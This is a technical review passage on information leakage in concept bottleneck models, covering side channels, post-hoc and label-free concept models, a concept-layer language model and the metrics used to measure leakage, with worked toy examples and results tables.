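A model that ignores its concepts can still score well above zero. If 90 per cent of the knees in the example were mild, the model could answer "mild" for every knee once z was removed and get an SIS of 90 per cent. An SIS therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant answer. Debot and Marra used a modified SIS on one of their two datasets because its classes were very uneven.

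The paper also gives a formula for how far an SIS measured on a test set might be from the true one. Its example is a score of 60 per cent on 1,000 examples, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 62. But setting the bound it cites, 2e^(−2nε²), equal to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives a margin ε of about 4.3 points, so the interval should be about 56 to 64.

### Models trained only for accuracy

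Debot and Marra measured SIS on five types of side-channel model, including concept embedding models, using two datasets. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the models predicted whether a face was male, young or attractive. The concepts, such as hair colour, are not sufficient for this task. In MNIST-Addition, the concepts are two handwritten digits and the label is their sum, so the concepts completely determine the label.

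All the models used hard concepts, thresholded at 50 per cent, and the researchers blocked label errors from flowing back through the concept values. Despite these precautions against leakage, models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on their side channels. This happened even on the addition task when f was flexible enough to add the digits, which made a side channel unnecessary.

This result is much less reassuring than the one Havasi and colleagues got from interventions, perhaps partly because of a difference in training. Debot and Marra trained f mainly on predicted concepts. In two of the five types of model, training occasionally replaced a predicted concept with its true value, which can make f rely more on c than on z. The other three types were trained without these replacements.

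The low scores may also be slightly too low. For models whose side channel is a vector, Debot and Marra replaced that vector with its average over all training images. If a model's vectors form separate clusters, the average may lie in the empty space between them, where f's output is arbitrary. The answer might then change because the average vector was an unusual input, even if the model normally relied mostly on its concepts.

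Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the model's predictions with and without the side channel. The fixed value that replaces z when it is absent is also learned, so f is trained on inputs containing that value. The penalty made the models much less dependent on z and more responsive to interventions, and the designer can adjust its weight to choose how much accuracy to give up. On the addition task, the models with a flexible f kept high accuracy while hardly using the side channel.

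Most of the models with a simpler f had to choose between accuracy and using the concepts, even though the concept set was complete. Debot and Marra explain why with the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule. A side channel can compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and a linear f can then add the two results. Here z supplies a calculation that f can't do, but no new information about the label. A linear f makes a model easier to inspect, but it can also move the important part of the calculation into units that no one can interpret.

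On CelebA, the penalty lowered one linear model's accuracy only slightly, from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights that f used to predict "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel units. The penalty sharply reduced the side channel's total weight, leaving the largest weights on concepts such as grey hair.

A simpler remedy is to switch the side channel off at random during training, so that f sometimes has to predict the label from the concepts alone. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this kind of dropout and explains that it slows the learning of the side channel. The paper measures reliance with

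φ_c / (φ_c + φ_z),

where φ_c and φ_z are the shares of the model's predictive power that come from the concepts and the side channel. The method for dividing the credit, called SAGE, considers how much each input improves the predictions both on its own and when the other is already available. Models with almost no dropout fell below the paper's threshold for interpretability. Those with a dropout rate of 0.1 stayed above it until the researchers had removed roughly 40 per cent of the concepts. More complete concept sets needed less dropout.

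When Debot and Marra tried a version of dropout on one of their models, it raised SIS less than their penalty did. This makes sense, because dropout trains f to work without z but does not penalize it for using z when z is available.

Another approach, which Zabounidis and colleagues proposed in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023), tries to keep z from repeating information already in the concepts. This addresses Koh and colleagues' worry that a concept's old value could survive in the side channel after a user changes it. In the invented collection, z could record only whether a knee is an exception, meaning severe without a spur or mild with one. Exceptions make up 20 per cent of knees with a spur and 20 per cent of those without, so z contains no information about the spur. On its own, z also gives no information about the grade, so f has to use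 both inputs.

Debot and Marra object that separating z from the concepts is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to rely on its concepts. Even when separated, z can supply a lot of information unrelated to the concepts and dominate the answer. And a model that never uses z depends only on its concepts, whatever z contains. When the concepts determine the label, the separation would also stop a rule-selecting side channel from choosing its rules sensibly, because everything relevant to that choice is in the concepts.

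### Language models with a concept layer

A company called Guide Labs has built language models with a concept layer, which raise the same question at a much larger scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe its design. A language model normally computes a hidden state, a long vector h, and uses it to score every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their model first converts h into activations between 0 and 1 for a set of known concepts, such as "legal" or "apology", and for a larger set of unknown concepts. It then builds a new vector,

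h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ,

where kᵢ and uⱼ are the activations of the known and unknown concepts, and Kᵢ and Uⱼ are vectors that the model has learned for them. Only h̄ goes on to the output layer. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each token is exactly the sum of one contribution per concept, and a user can set any activation to zero and recompute the score.

The known concepts have human labels, though only for whole passages of text. The unknown concepts have no labels, which makes them a side channel in the sense used here, even though every prediction passes through the concept layer. One part of the training loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever part of h the known ones do not account for. Another penalises covariance between the two groups, but covariance measures only linear dependence. Ismail and colleagues also tested for more general dependence and report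 that the groups were more independent in larger models.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents the finished model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It uses about 33,000 known concepts and about 100,000 learned during training. It also has a separate residual for everything else, which the earlier description did not include. The company reports that the concepts account for over 84 per cent of the contribution to token scores on held-out text, and that removing the residual had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks.

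The removal test is better evidence than the concepts' share of the score. If the concepts contributed 8.4 points to each of two candidate tokens and the residual added 1.6 to one of them, the concepts would supply 84 per cent of the winning score, but the residual would determine which token won. Removing the residual would show this because the two tokens would then be tied.

Both figures come from the company and count the discovered and known concepts together. They suggest that the model makes little use of the residual, but they don't show how much it relies on the 33,000 concepts with human labels. Testing that would also require removing the discovered concepts or holding them fixed. The known concepts could also leak information in the ordinary way, because in the published design their activations are soft and the model learns them jointly with its text predictions. Removing side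 channels would not reveal this leakage.

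## 2022 to 2026: concepts labelled by language and vision models

Most image datasets have no concept labels, unlike the text that Guide Labs used. Since 2022, researchers have built many CBMs that take their concepts from other datasets or models.

The post-hoc CBMs of Yuksekgonul and colleagues start from a network that already works and freeze it. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list z of d numbers. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of example images with and without it, which can come from any dataset, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of embeddings. If cᵢ is the vector perpendicular to the boundary for concept i, an image's score for that concept is

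sᵢ = (z · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖².

The label predictor f is usually a linear layer on these scores. The scores are soft, but they aren't probabilities and can fall outside the range 0 to 1. In the paper's illustration, a zebra scores 0.8 for "stripes", 1.2 for "horse" and −0.5 for "hands".

When there are no example images, the vector cᵢ can come from text. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, converts images and texts into vectors of the same length and places an image near the texts that describe it. The vector for the word "stripes" can therefore replace the boundary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their words from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". On CIFAR-100, a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings was 70.1 per cent accurate. A post-hoc model with 170 concepts learned from example images reached 52.0 per cent, and one with 527 text concepts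 reached 60.0 per cent.

Label-free CBMs, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, also choose concepts automatically. A language model lists visual features for each class, and CLIP scores every training image against every feature. The concept predictor g, a linear layer on a frozen network's embedding, learns to reproduce those scores, and f learns to predict the label from g's output. As in any sequential model, errors in predicting the label do not affect g's training, but f learns from soft concept predictions, of which there may be thousands.

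### Why meaningless concepts can work

In a toy example, an embedding has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and a linear classifier recognises gulls by the sum 3z₁ + z₂. The bottleneck contains two concepts unrelated to gulls: "violin", with the score z₁ + z₂, and "Tuesday", with the score z₁ − z₂. Twice the violin score plus the Tuesday score is 3z₁ + z₂, so f can recognise gulls exactly as well as the original classifier did, and the explanation will give "violin" a weight of 2 and "Tuesday" a weight of 1.

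The same algebra works at any size. Write the k scores as s = Wz, where W has one row per concept and d columns. A linear classifier on the embedding computes w · z + b. A linear f with weights v computes

v · s + b = (Wᵀv) · z + b,

so f matches the classifier if Wᵀv = w. When at least d of the concepts are linearly independent, this equation has a solution for every w. The names of the concepts appear nowhere in it.

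With fewer than d concepts, f can only approximate the classifier. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how well it does when the entries of W are random. On average, k random directions capture a share k/d of the squared length of w, so the expected squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero at k = d.

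Even d concepts may be more than necessary. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a network's embeddings tend to occupy only a small part of the available space. If they lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to recover every embedding exactly. Passing the scores through an invertible function such as tanh doesn't prevent this if f is flexible enough to undo it. Rounding can't be undone in this way, although the random hyperplanes of 2021 predicted parity fairly well even as zeros and ones.

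Unlike a random hyperplane, a word has a meaning. The true value of "violin" is "no" for every photograph of a bird, so any information about the species in the "violin" score is leakage in the strict sense.

Srivastava and colleagues cite two experiments with random concepts or words. Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that randomly selected concepts approached the accuracy of carefully selected ones as the number of concepts grew. Roth and colleagues found in the same year that random words and characters did about as well as real descriptions when CLIP classified images without further training. The second result is less relevant here because that setting has no trained f that could learn to decode anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random directions instead of words. On CIFAR-100, models with concepts from a labelled dataset, ConceptNet or GPT-3 were only marginally more accurate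 than models with a random W of the same size.

### Limiting how many concepts a class can use

The solution v generally needs about as many non-zero weights as the embedding has dimensions, so Srivastava and colleagues limit how many weights can be non-zero. They define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to read through.

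Their own model, VLG-CBM, also differs in using an object detector, Grounding DINO, to label concepts. A language model proposes the concepts, and the detector searches the image for each one and draws a box around any it finds. A concept counts as present if the detector's confidence score is high enough, which removes concepts that can't be seen, such as "loud music". On the bird photographs (CUB), the detector found about 97 per cent of the concepts that were present, and about 72 per cent of its detections were correct.

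The table gives label accuracy. "Random" is an untrained g with random weights, and the last row uses a network already trained to identify the same bird species.

| Dataset | Random, NEC 5 | Random, average over NEC 5 to 30 | Label-free, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 77.5% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 47.2% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | 18.0% | 39.6% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
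| CUB, CLIP embedding | 25.4% | 40.1% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, bird network | 68.9% | 73.4% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In the first four rows, the limit works as intended. Predictions from five random scores per class are poor, and predictions from VLG-CBM's concepts are much better.

The NEC limit restricts how many concepts f can combine, whereas binary values restrict how much information each concept can carry. Under the NEC limit, each concept is still a real number at full precision. The limit therefore prevents reconstruction of the embedding, which depends on adding up many scores, but not a leak through a single score. An NEC of 1 would not have prevented the leak in the joint knee models in the one-concept test. VLG-CBM avoids this single-score leak because its g never learns from label errors.

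In the last row, which uses the bird network, random weights reached 68.9 per cent at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.5 for the label-free model. The network had already learned to separate the 200 species, so a few arbitrary measurements of its embedding are probably enough to tell most of them apart, especially when f can use any five of the 512. A low NEC is therefore weak protection against leakage when the frozen network was trained on the labels the CBM is meant to explain.

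The limit does help with the dependence condition. Many CBMs display only the few concepts that contributed most to an answer, while f uses hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class in several bird classifiers and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 49 per cent for the label-free model, 81 per cent for LaBo and 98 per cent for LM4CV. It was 0.12 per cent for VLG-CBM, as expected, because that model had only about five weights per class to begin with.

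*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. The model correctly labelled a photograph "frying", and the largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But 332 concepts contributed to the label, and the smallest 307 together contributed about as much as the top eight. When the researchers kept only the top 25, the label changed to "cooking".

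### Gender bias that survived the bottleneck

Tong and colleagues studied fairness, reasoning that a bottleneck of objects and places should keep information about a person's face and clothing from reaching f. This should make it harder for a model to associate activities with men or women. They tested the idea on 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities, taken from the ImSitu dataset. GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and CLIP scored the images against them.

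To measure bias amplification, they first test how accurately one can guess a person's gender from the activity the model predicts. They then randomly corrupt the true activity labels until these are only as accurate as the model's predictions, and subtract how accurately one can guess gender from the corrupted labels. The difference is the association with gender that the model's error rate doesn't explain.

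| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on CLIP embedding, no bottleneck | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| CBM with sparse weights | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| CBM with top-scoring concepts only | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The ordinary CBM removed only half a percentage point of the bias. The researchers then asked a language model to pick out the concepts most associated with gender, removed the 46 worst and retrained f, but bias did not fall. They suggest that the retrained model used gender information in the remaining concepts. The algebra above makes this plausible. They started with up to 1,976 concepts, and the CLIP encoder they name outputs 512 numbers, so deleting 46 concepts may not remove any direction from what f can reconstruct. When they instead kept the old f and set the scores of the removed concepts to zero at test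 time, bias fell by 0.3 points.

Some of this may not be leakage, because some concepts are more common in photographs of one gender. Even a perfectly accurate value for "a necktie" would help predict gender. But when Tong and colleagues trained a model to predict gender from the concepts, the ten strongest signs of a man included not only "a necktie" but also "clay" and "a mat", which have no obvious connection to gender.

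Keeping only the k highest scores for each image and setting the rest to zero worked better than making f's weights sparse. With 30 concepts per image, accuracy was 37.5 per cent, against about 12 per cent for a sparse f that used 31 on average. Rounding the scores to steps of half a standard deviation, a partial move towards hard values, reduced bias a little further when k was large. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict gender from the model's output and the model is trained to prevent this, gave the biggest improvement. This method requires gender labels. It also lowered the bias of the classifier without a bottleneck, to 7.21 per cent.

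### When the scores do not match their names

Schmalwasser and colleagues consider g but not f, and call g faithful if it predicts the named concepts on the images where the model will be used. This definition covers only part of the meaning condition, because it doesn't rule out leakage.

They identify two ways for a post-hoc g to fail. In the first, g is trained to recognise "striped" in one kind of image and then applied to another kind, where the network represents stripes differently. In the second, g is trained on the right images, but the model that labels them makes systematic mistakes, such as reporting a boat whenever it detects water.

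They tested both on Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple objects with known shape, colour and texture. For the last column, they replaced the learned f with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes.

| How g learned the concepts | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, learned f | Label accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects per image, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
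| Several objects per image, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Unrelated patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, a quarter of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned f was almost perfect in every row, whatever had happened to the concepts, because it had learned which answers went with g's outputs. The correct rule, which treats each output as the concept it is named after, failed wherever the names were badly wrong. An f trained independently on true concepts should behave much like that rule. Independent training therefore can't repair a mislabelled concept, but it makes the problem noticeable by producing wrong answers.

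VLG-CBM's labelling method did worst, scoring 4 per cent where guessing would give about 3. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural images, had trouble detecting these geometric shapes at all. A concept predictor g that marks most concepts as absent can still be correct on about 85 per cent of them if most are absent from any given image. The detector did far better on images of real birds, so the 4 per cent doesn't show how well VLG-CBM works in general.

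For the first kind of failure, the paper proposes a test that needs no concept labels for the task. The test trains a simple classifier to tell the embeddings of the two image collections apart and computes 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the collections are indistinguishable and 2 if the classifier makes no errors. On Elements, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy that g lost in moving between collections.

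The test for machine-made labels comes from the gradient of the loss. If c̃ is the machine's label, c* the true one and z the embedding, a g trained to its optimum on c̃ is also optimal for c* when

E[(c̃ − c*) z] = 0,

that is, when the labelling errors have no linear relation to anything in the embedding. Large errors do no harm if they are unsystematic. Random flips don't strictly satisfy this, because a flip can only remove a concept that is present or add one that is absent. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the ideal predictions move from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75. They stay on the correct side of 0.5, which would explain the 98 per cent in the table.

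Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling methods by the average correlation between their errors and the embedding. Grounding DINO ranked best at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. Under the correct rule, the order is reversed. They also say that the size of the errors matters, but on this evidence the correlation alone is not a useful way to rank the methods. Computing it also requires true concept labels, which people who build post-hoc models usually lack.

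Unfaithful concepts and leakage can each occur without the other. When the concept predictor g was trained on task images with true labels, its concept error was zero, but the learned label predictor f still used extra information in the concept scores. Its leakage score on a published measure was 0.56, where zero means no leakage. Conversely, if f is replaced with the correct rule, the leakage score is zero by definition, even when g was trained on unrelated patterns and its concepts were often wrong.

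### Training against leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, train g and f jointly and add a penalty for leakage to the loss. For each concept, with true value c, predicted value ĉ and label y, the penalty is

[(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)]².

With four equally common classes, H(y) is 2 bits. If the true concept gives 0.3 bits about the class and the predicted one gives 0.7, the penalty is (0.4/2)² = 0.04. Squaring the difference also penalises a predicted concept that gives too little information about the class. To make the expression differentiable, the researchers estimate the distribution of each concept's values with smooth curves instead of sorting the values into bins.

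The penalty compares how much information there is, not what it is about, and it treats each concept separately. It would therefore not penalize label information encoded jointly in two concepts if neither concept was informative about the label by itself.

Their main example uses news articles with photographs in four categories: sports, music, food and technology. The language model Claude proposed 195 concepts, including "athletic performance". Early in training, this concept had its highest values for sports articles, as it should. But its values also differed clearly between food, music and technology, even though there is no reason for a food article to show more athletic performance than a music article. Later in training, the values for those three categories were nearly the same. The concept predictions had also become more accurate by then, so the penalty may not explain the whole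 change.

A separate comparison better isolates the penalty's effect. Adding the penalty reduced average leakage, measured as excess information divided by H(y), from 0.279 to 0.075, while label accuracy fell only from 98.18 to 97.97 per cent. Replacing the linear f with one that learns a curve for each concept also lowered leakage, from 0.208 to 0.145, because with a more flexible f, less of the label prediction has to happen in g.

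Independent training achieved much of this without any penalty. On the news data with the smaller CLIP model, leakage was 0.388 for a label-free model, 0.027 for an independent one and 0.005 for the new model. Label accuracy was 97.7 per cent for the new model and 97.3 per cent for the independent one. Moreau and colleagues state that their model leaked least on every dataset, but they report leakage of 0.045 for it and 0.025 for the independent model on 15 bird species with the larger CLIP model. The comparison also favours the new model because it was the only one trained on nearly the same quantity that the researchers then measured.

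In the intervention test on the news data, only the new model kept improving as true values replaced more of its predicted concepts. The label-free model hardly changed, and another model, which had used a side channel during training, got worse. The independent model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly, although its f had been trained on true values.

The "true" values in this test are similarity scores that CLIP assigned to the photographs and a language model assigned to the text. An intervention therefore replaced one model's estimate of "athletic performance" with another's. The results show that the new model's f works well with those scores, but no person checked whether the scores measure athletic performance.

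## 2023 to 2026: measuring leakage

Before 2023, researchers mostly inferred leakage indirectly, either from a soft model predicting the label better than a hard one or from a model getting worse when an expert corrected its concepts. But longer training or a larger f can also make a soft model more accurate than a hard one, and interventions can fail without leakage, as they probably did for the autoregressive model on CIFAR-100.

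Ordinary accuracy figures are even less informative. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* uses synthetic datasets to compare pairs of CBMs whose accuracy figures are similar until someone intervenes on the concepts. The last column shows the accuracy lost to leakage after a full correction. This is the accuracy of f when trained separately on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the CBM once all its concepts are set to their true values.

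| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| TabularToy, logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites, logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| dSprites, logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points |
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

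The last model predicted almost every concept correctly, so correcting its concepts did little more than round values such as 0.9 to 1. But this reduced its label accuracy to about 33 per cent.

The paper treats a bad response to interventions as proof of leakage and a good response as inconclusive. The CIFAR-100 result shows that a bad response is not proof. An intervention curve also describes the model as a whole, so it can't show which concept leaks.

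### What a direct measure compares

A direct measure compares the information in a predicted concept with the information in the true one. Suppose half the knees in a new invented collection are severe, and the concepts are "left knee" and "male patient". Each is true of half the knees and unrelated to the grade and to the other concept, so the true concepts give 0 bits about the grade. Now let g produce these values for "left knee", and exact zeros and ones for "male patient":

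| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Left knee | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Right knee | 0.3 | 0.1 |

As in the first bone-spur example, each value of the soft prediction identifies the grade, so the prediction gives 1 bit of information about the grade. All of that information is leakage, but not every published score detects it.

### Purity scores

Mahinpei and colleagues had checked informally whether the unit for one concept could predict another. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, turned this check into a score. For every pair of concepts, they train a small network to predict the true value of concept j from the predicted value of concept i. The network's AUC on test data is entry (i, j) of a matrix π(ĉ, c). A second matrix, π(c, c), comes from the same procedure with true concepts as the input. The oracle impurity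 score for k concepts is

OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Subtracting the second matrix allows for real associations between concepts, such as the one between yellow crowns and yellow bellies.

In the invented collection, the OIS is 0, because "left knee" reveals the grade but not the patient's sex, and the label doesn't appear in the formula. If the extra information were about sex instead, one entry would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the OIS would be (2/2) × 0.5 = 0.5. The same leak among 112 concepts would give an OIS of 0.009.

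Missing information also raises the score. Suppose ten unrelated concepts have no leakage, but each predicts its own true value with an AUC of 0.9 instead of 1. The OIS is then 0.2 × √(10 × 0.01), or about 0.06. This may partly explain why *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found clearly non-zero scores for hard models, about as high as those of some very leaky soft ones. The score also varied a lot between repeated evaluations of the same model, because each evaluation trains a new set of networks.

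A second score, the niche impurity score (NIS), detects information spread over several units. For each true concept, it excludes the predicted concepts whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold β. A network is then trained to predict the concept from the remaining units, and the NIS is the network's AUC averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 should mean that the remaining units contain no information about the concept.

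But once β exceeds the correlation between a concept and its own prediction, the remaining units include that prediction too. If a hard prediction of a balanced concept is right 90 per cent of the time, the correlation is 0.8. The network can therefore use the concept's own prediction over the top fifth of the thresholds, with an AUC of 0.9. The NIS is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 even if nothing leaks. In the later tests, the NIS was high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose.

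Galliamov and colleagues still reported both scores in 2026. Neither score can detect a concept predictor that relies on the wrong part of the image, because both only compare predictions with true values. Raman and colleagues computed both scores for models of different depths on images of two objects and found almost no impurity, even for the models that depended heavily on irrelevant regions.

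### Finding the leak in a decision tree

Unlike the purity scores, the conditional mutual information that Ragkousis and Parbhoo use includes the label. It is the difference between two uncertainties:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

In the invented collection, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the grade and the soft concepts leave none, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

To estimate this, they use a decision tree as f. The tree sorts examples through a series of tests on the concepts, and each series ends in a leaf, a group of examples that get the same prediction. The researchers train the first tree on true concepts only. They then try to grow a smaller tree from each leaf, using g's probabilities for the concepts on the path to that leaf. They keep the same minimum number of examples per leaf, so a new split can't come merely from allowing smaller groups. If there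 is a useful split, the user can see which concept's probabilities it used and for which group of examples.

The size of the leak is the split's information gain:

H(y in the leaf) − [share₁ × H(y in part 1) + share₂ × H(y in part 2)].

For example, a leaf with 50 severe and 50 mild knees has an entropy of 1 bit. If the question "is the probability of a spur above 0.8?" splits them into one group of 45 severe and 15 mild knees and another of 5 severe and 35 mild, the groups have entropies of 0.81 and 0.54 bits. The gain is then 1 − (0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54), or about 0.30 bits.

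Ragkousis and Parbhoo tried this on handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s, with concepts for the length, thickness and width of the digit. The first tree had 15 leaves. With a sequentially trained g, leakage extended three of them. The split with the biggest gain used the probability of "large length". It gained 0.23 bits and raised accuracy in that leaf from 45 to 58 per cent. With a jointly trained g, leakage extended six leaves. The gain in the same leaf was 0.97 bits, and accuracy rose to 81 per cent.

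On the bird photographs, the researchers kept 45 of the 112 concepts, which were too few to separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by testing whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was below 70 per cent. A user can see this rule and choose to ignore it, using the first tree instead. Total leakage fell as the researchers added concepts.

Confining leakage to the ends of the tree loses most of the accuracy that leakage adds. Species accuracy was 46.5 per cent for the hard tree, 47.4 for the extended tree and 55.6 for a tree that could use sequentially learned probabilities from the first question onward.

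The estimate can be too high because a search over enough thresholds will often find one that separates the training examples slightly by chance. The estimate also conditions only on the concepts along the path. If the first tree couldn't split on another concept because too few examples would have fallen on one side, a soft value may supply information that this concept's true value also contains.

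### Comparing two classifiers

The same quantity can be estimated without a tree. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Their estimate is the difference between the average log losses:

leakage ≈ average of [−log p(y | c)] − average of [−log p(y | ĉ, c)].

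In the invented collection, the first classifier can only give each grade a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit. If the second gives the right grade a probability of 0.99, its loss is 0.014 bits, and the estimate is the difference between the losses, 0.986 bits. Because the second classifier receives all the concepts at once, this method can also detect a code that no single concept reveals.

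Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. Some of the input features determined the true concepts, and the others affected only the soft concepts and the label. Moving features from the second group to the first should reduce leakage. They tried 30 settings, with 500 to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts and three types of classifier. The leakage estimates fell as expected in nearly all the settings. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, gave the steadiest results.

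Some estimates were negative, though the real quantity can't be. A classifier's expected loss can be higher than the true uncertainty but not lower, and with little data the second classifier may do worse than the first because it has more inputs. The estimate is the difference between two numbers that are both too high, so it can be too high or too low. Makonnen and colleagues reduce the problem by calibrating the classifiers' probabilities. They tested only whether the estimates went down when they should, not whether the values in bits were accurate.

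### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores that use one or two concepts at a time. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

which is the excess information that Moreau and colleagues penalise, with negative values set to zero. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two predicted concepts give about each other:

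ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts or pairs of concepts. The table gives all the measures for the invented collection and for a second version in which "male patient" also encodes the grade in the same way.

| | Only "left knee" leaks | Both concepts leak |
|---|---|---|
| OIS | 0 | 0 |
| I(y; ĉ \| c) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
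| CTL, average | 0.5 | 1 |
| ICL, average | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second version, the ICL rises even though neither prediction reveals the true value of the other concept. Each prediction has an entropy of 2 bits, and the two share 1 bit because both encode the grade. So a high ICL may be a by-product of leakage about the label.

CTL can also miss a leak that the conditional measure detects. By the chain rule for mutual information,

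I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ).

The left side is the difference inside the CTL. The right side is the leaked information minus the information the prediction has lost. Suppose 80 per cent of severe knees and 20 per cent of mild ones have a spur, and a second sign occurs at the same rates, independently of the spur within each grade. If the "bone spur" unit encodes the second sign instead, its CTL is 0, because each sign gives 0.28 bits about the grade. The conditional measure is 0.18 bits. Concept accuracy would expose a mistake this large, but a smaller loss of information can still hide part of a leak.

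The researchers compared the scores with the accuracy lost after full correction, using CBMs that pass on probabilities or logits, with many values of λ. Three of the datasets are synthetic: TabularToy, which has three concepts and resembles the missing-concept dataset of Mahinpei and colleagues, and the shape images dSprites and 3dshapes, with five and six concepts. Each has one version with weakly related or unrelated concepts and one with strongly related concepts. The other two are CUB and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts and the labels benign and malignant. These are the correlations with the accuracy lost:

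| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, unrelated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

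CTL did better than OIS on every dataset. The paper claims the same for ICL, but OIS was slightly ahead in three of the eight rows. On skin lesions, CTL's correlation of 0.49 means it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, compared with about 70 per cent on the simpler version of 3dshapes. Some of the agreement may also come from the concept weight, λ, since a low value produces both more leakage and worse interventions.

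Both scores were close to zero for hard models, which the researchers take to be free of leakage by definition.

### What increases leakage

The paper then uses the scores to study four causes of leakage. The first is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as λ rose, but levelled off above zero. At a λ of about 10 or more, training could fail. TabularToy models reached 90 per cent label accuracy in only three of five runs, and leakage rose again in some 3dshapes models.

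Logits leaked more than probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. This fits the earlier calculation that f needs much smaller weights to read a code in logits.

Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. On CUB, for instance, the researchers kept 22 of the 112 concepts, which lowered the highest accuracy achievable with the true concepts from 100 to about 84 per cent.

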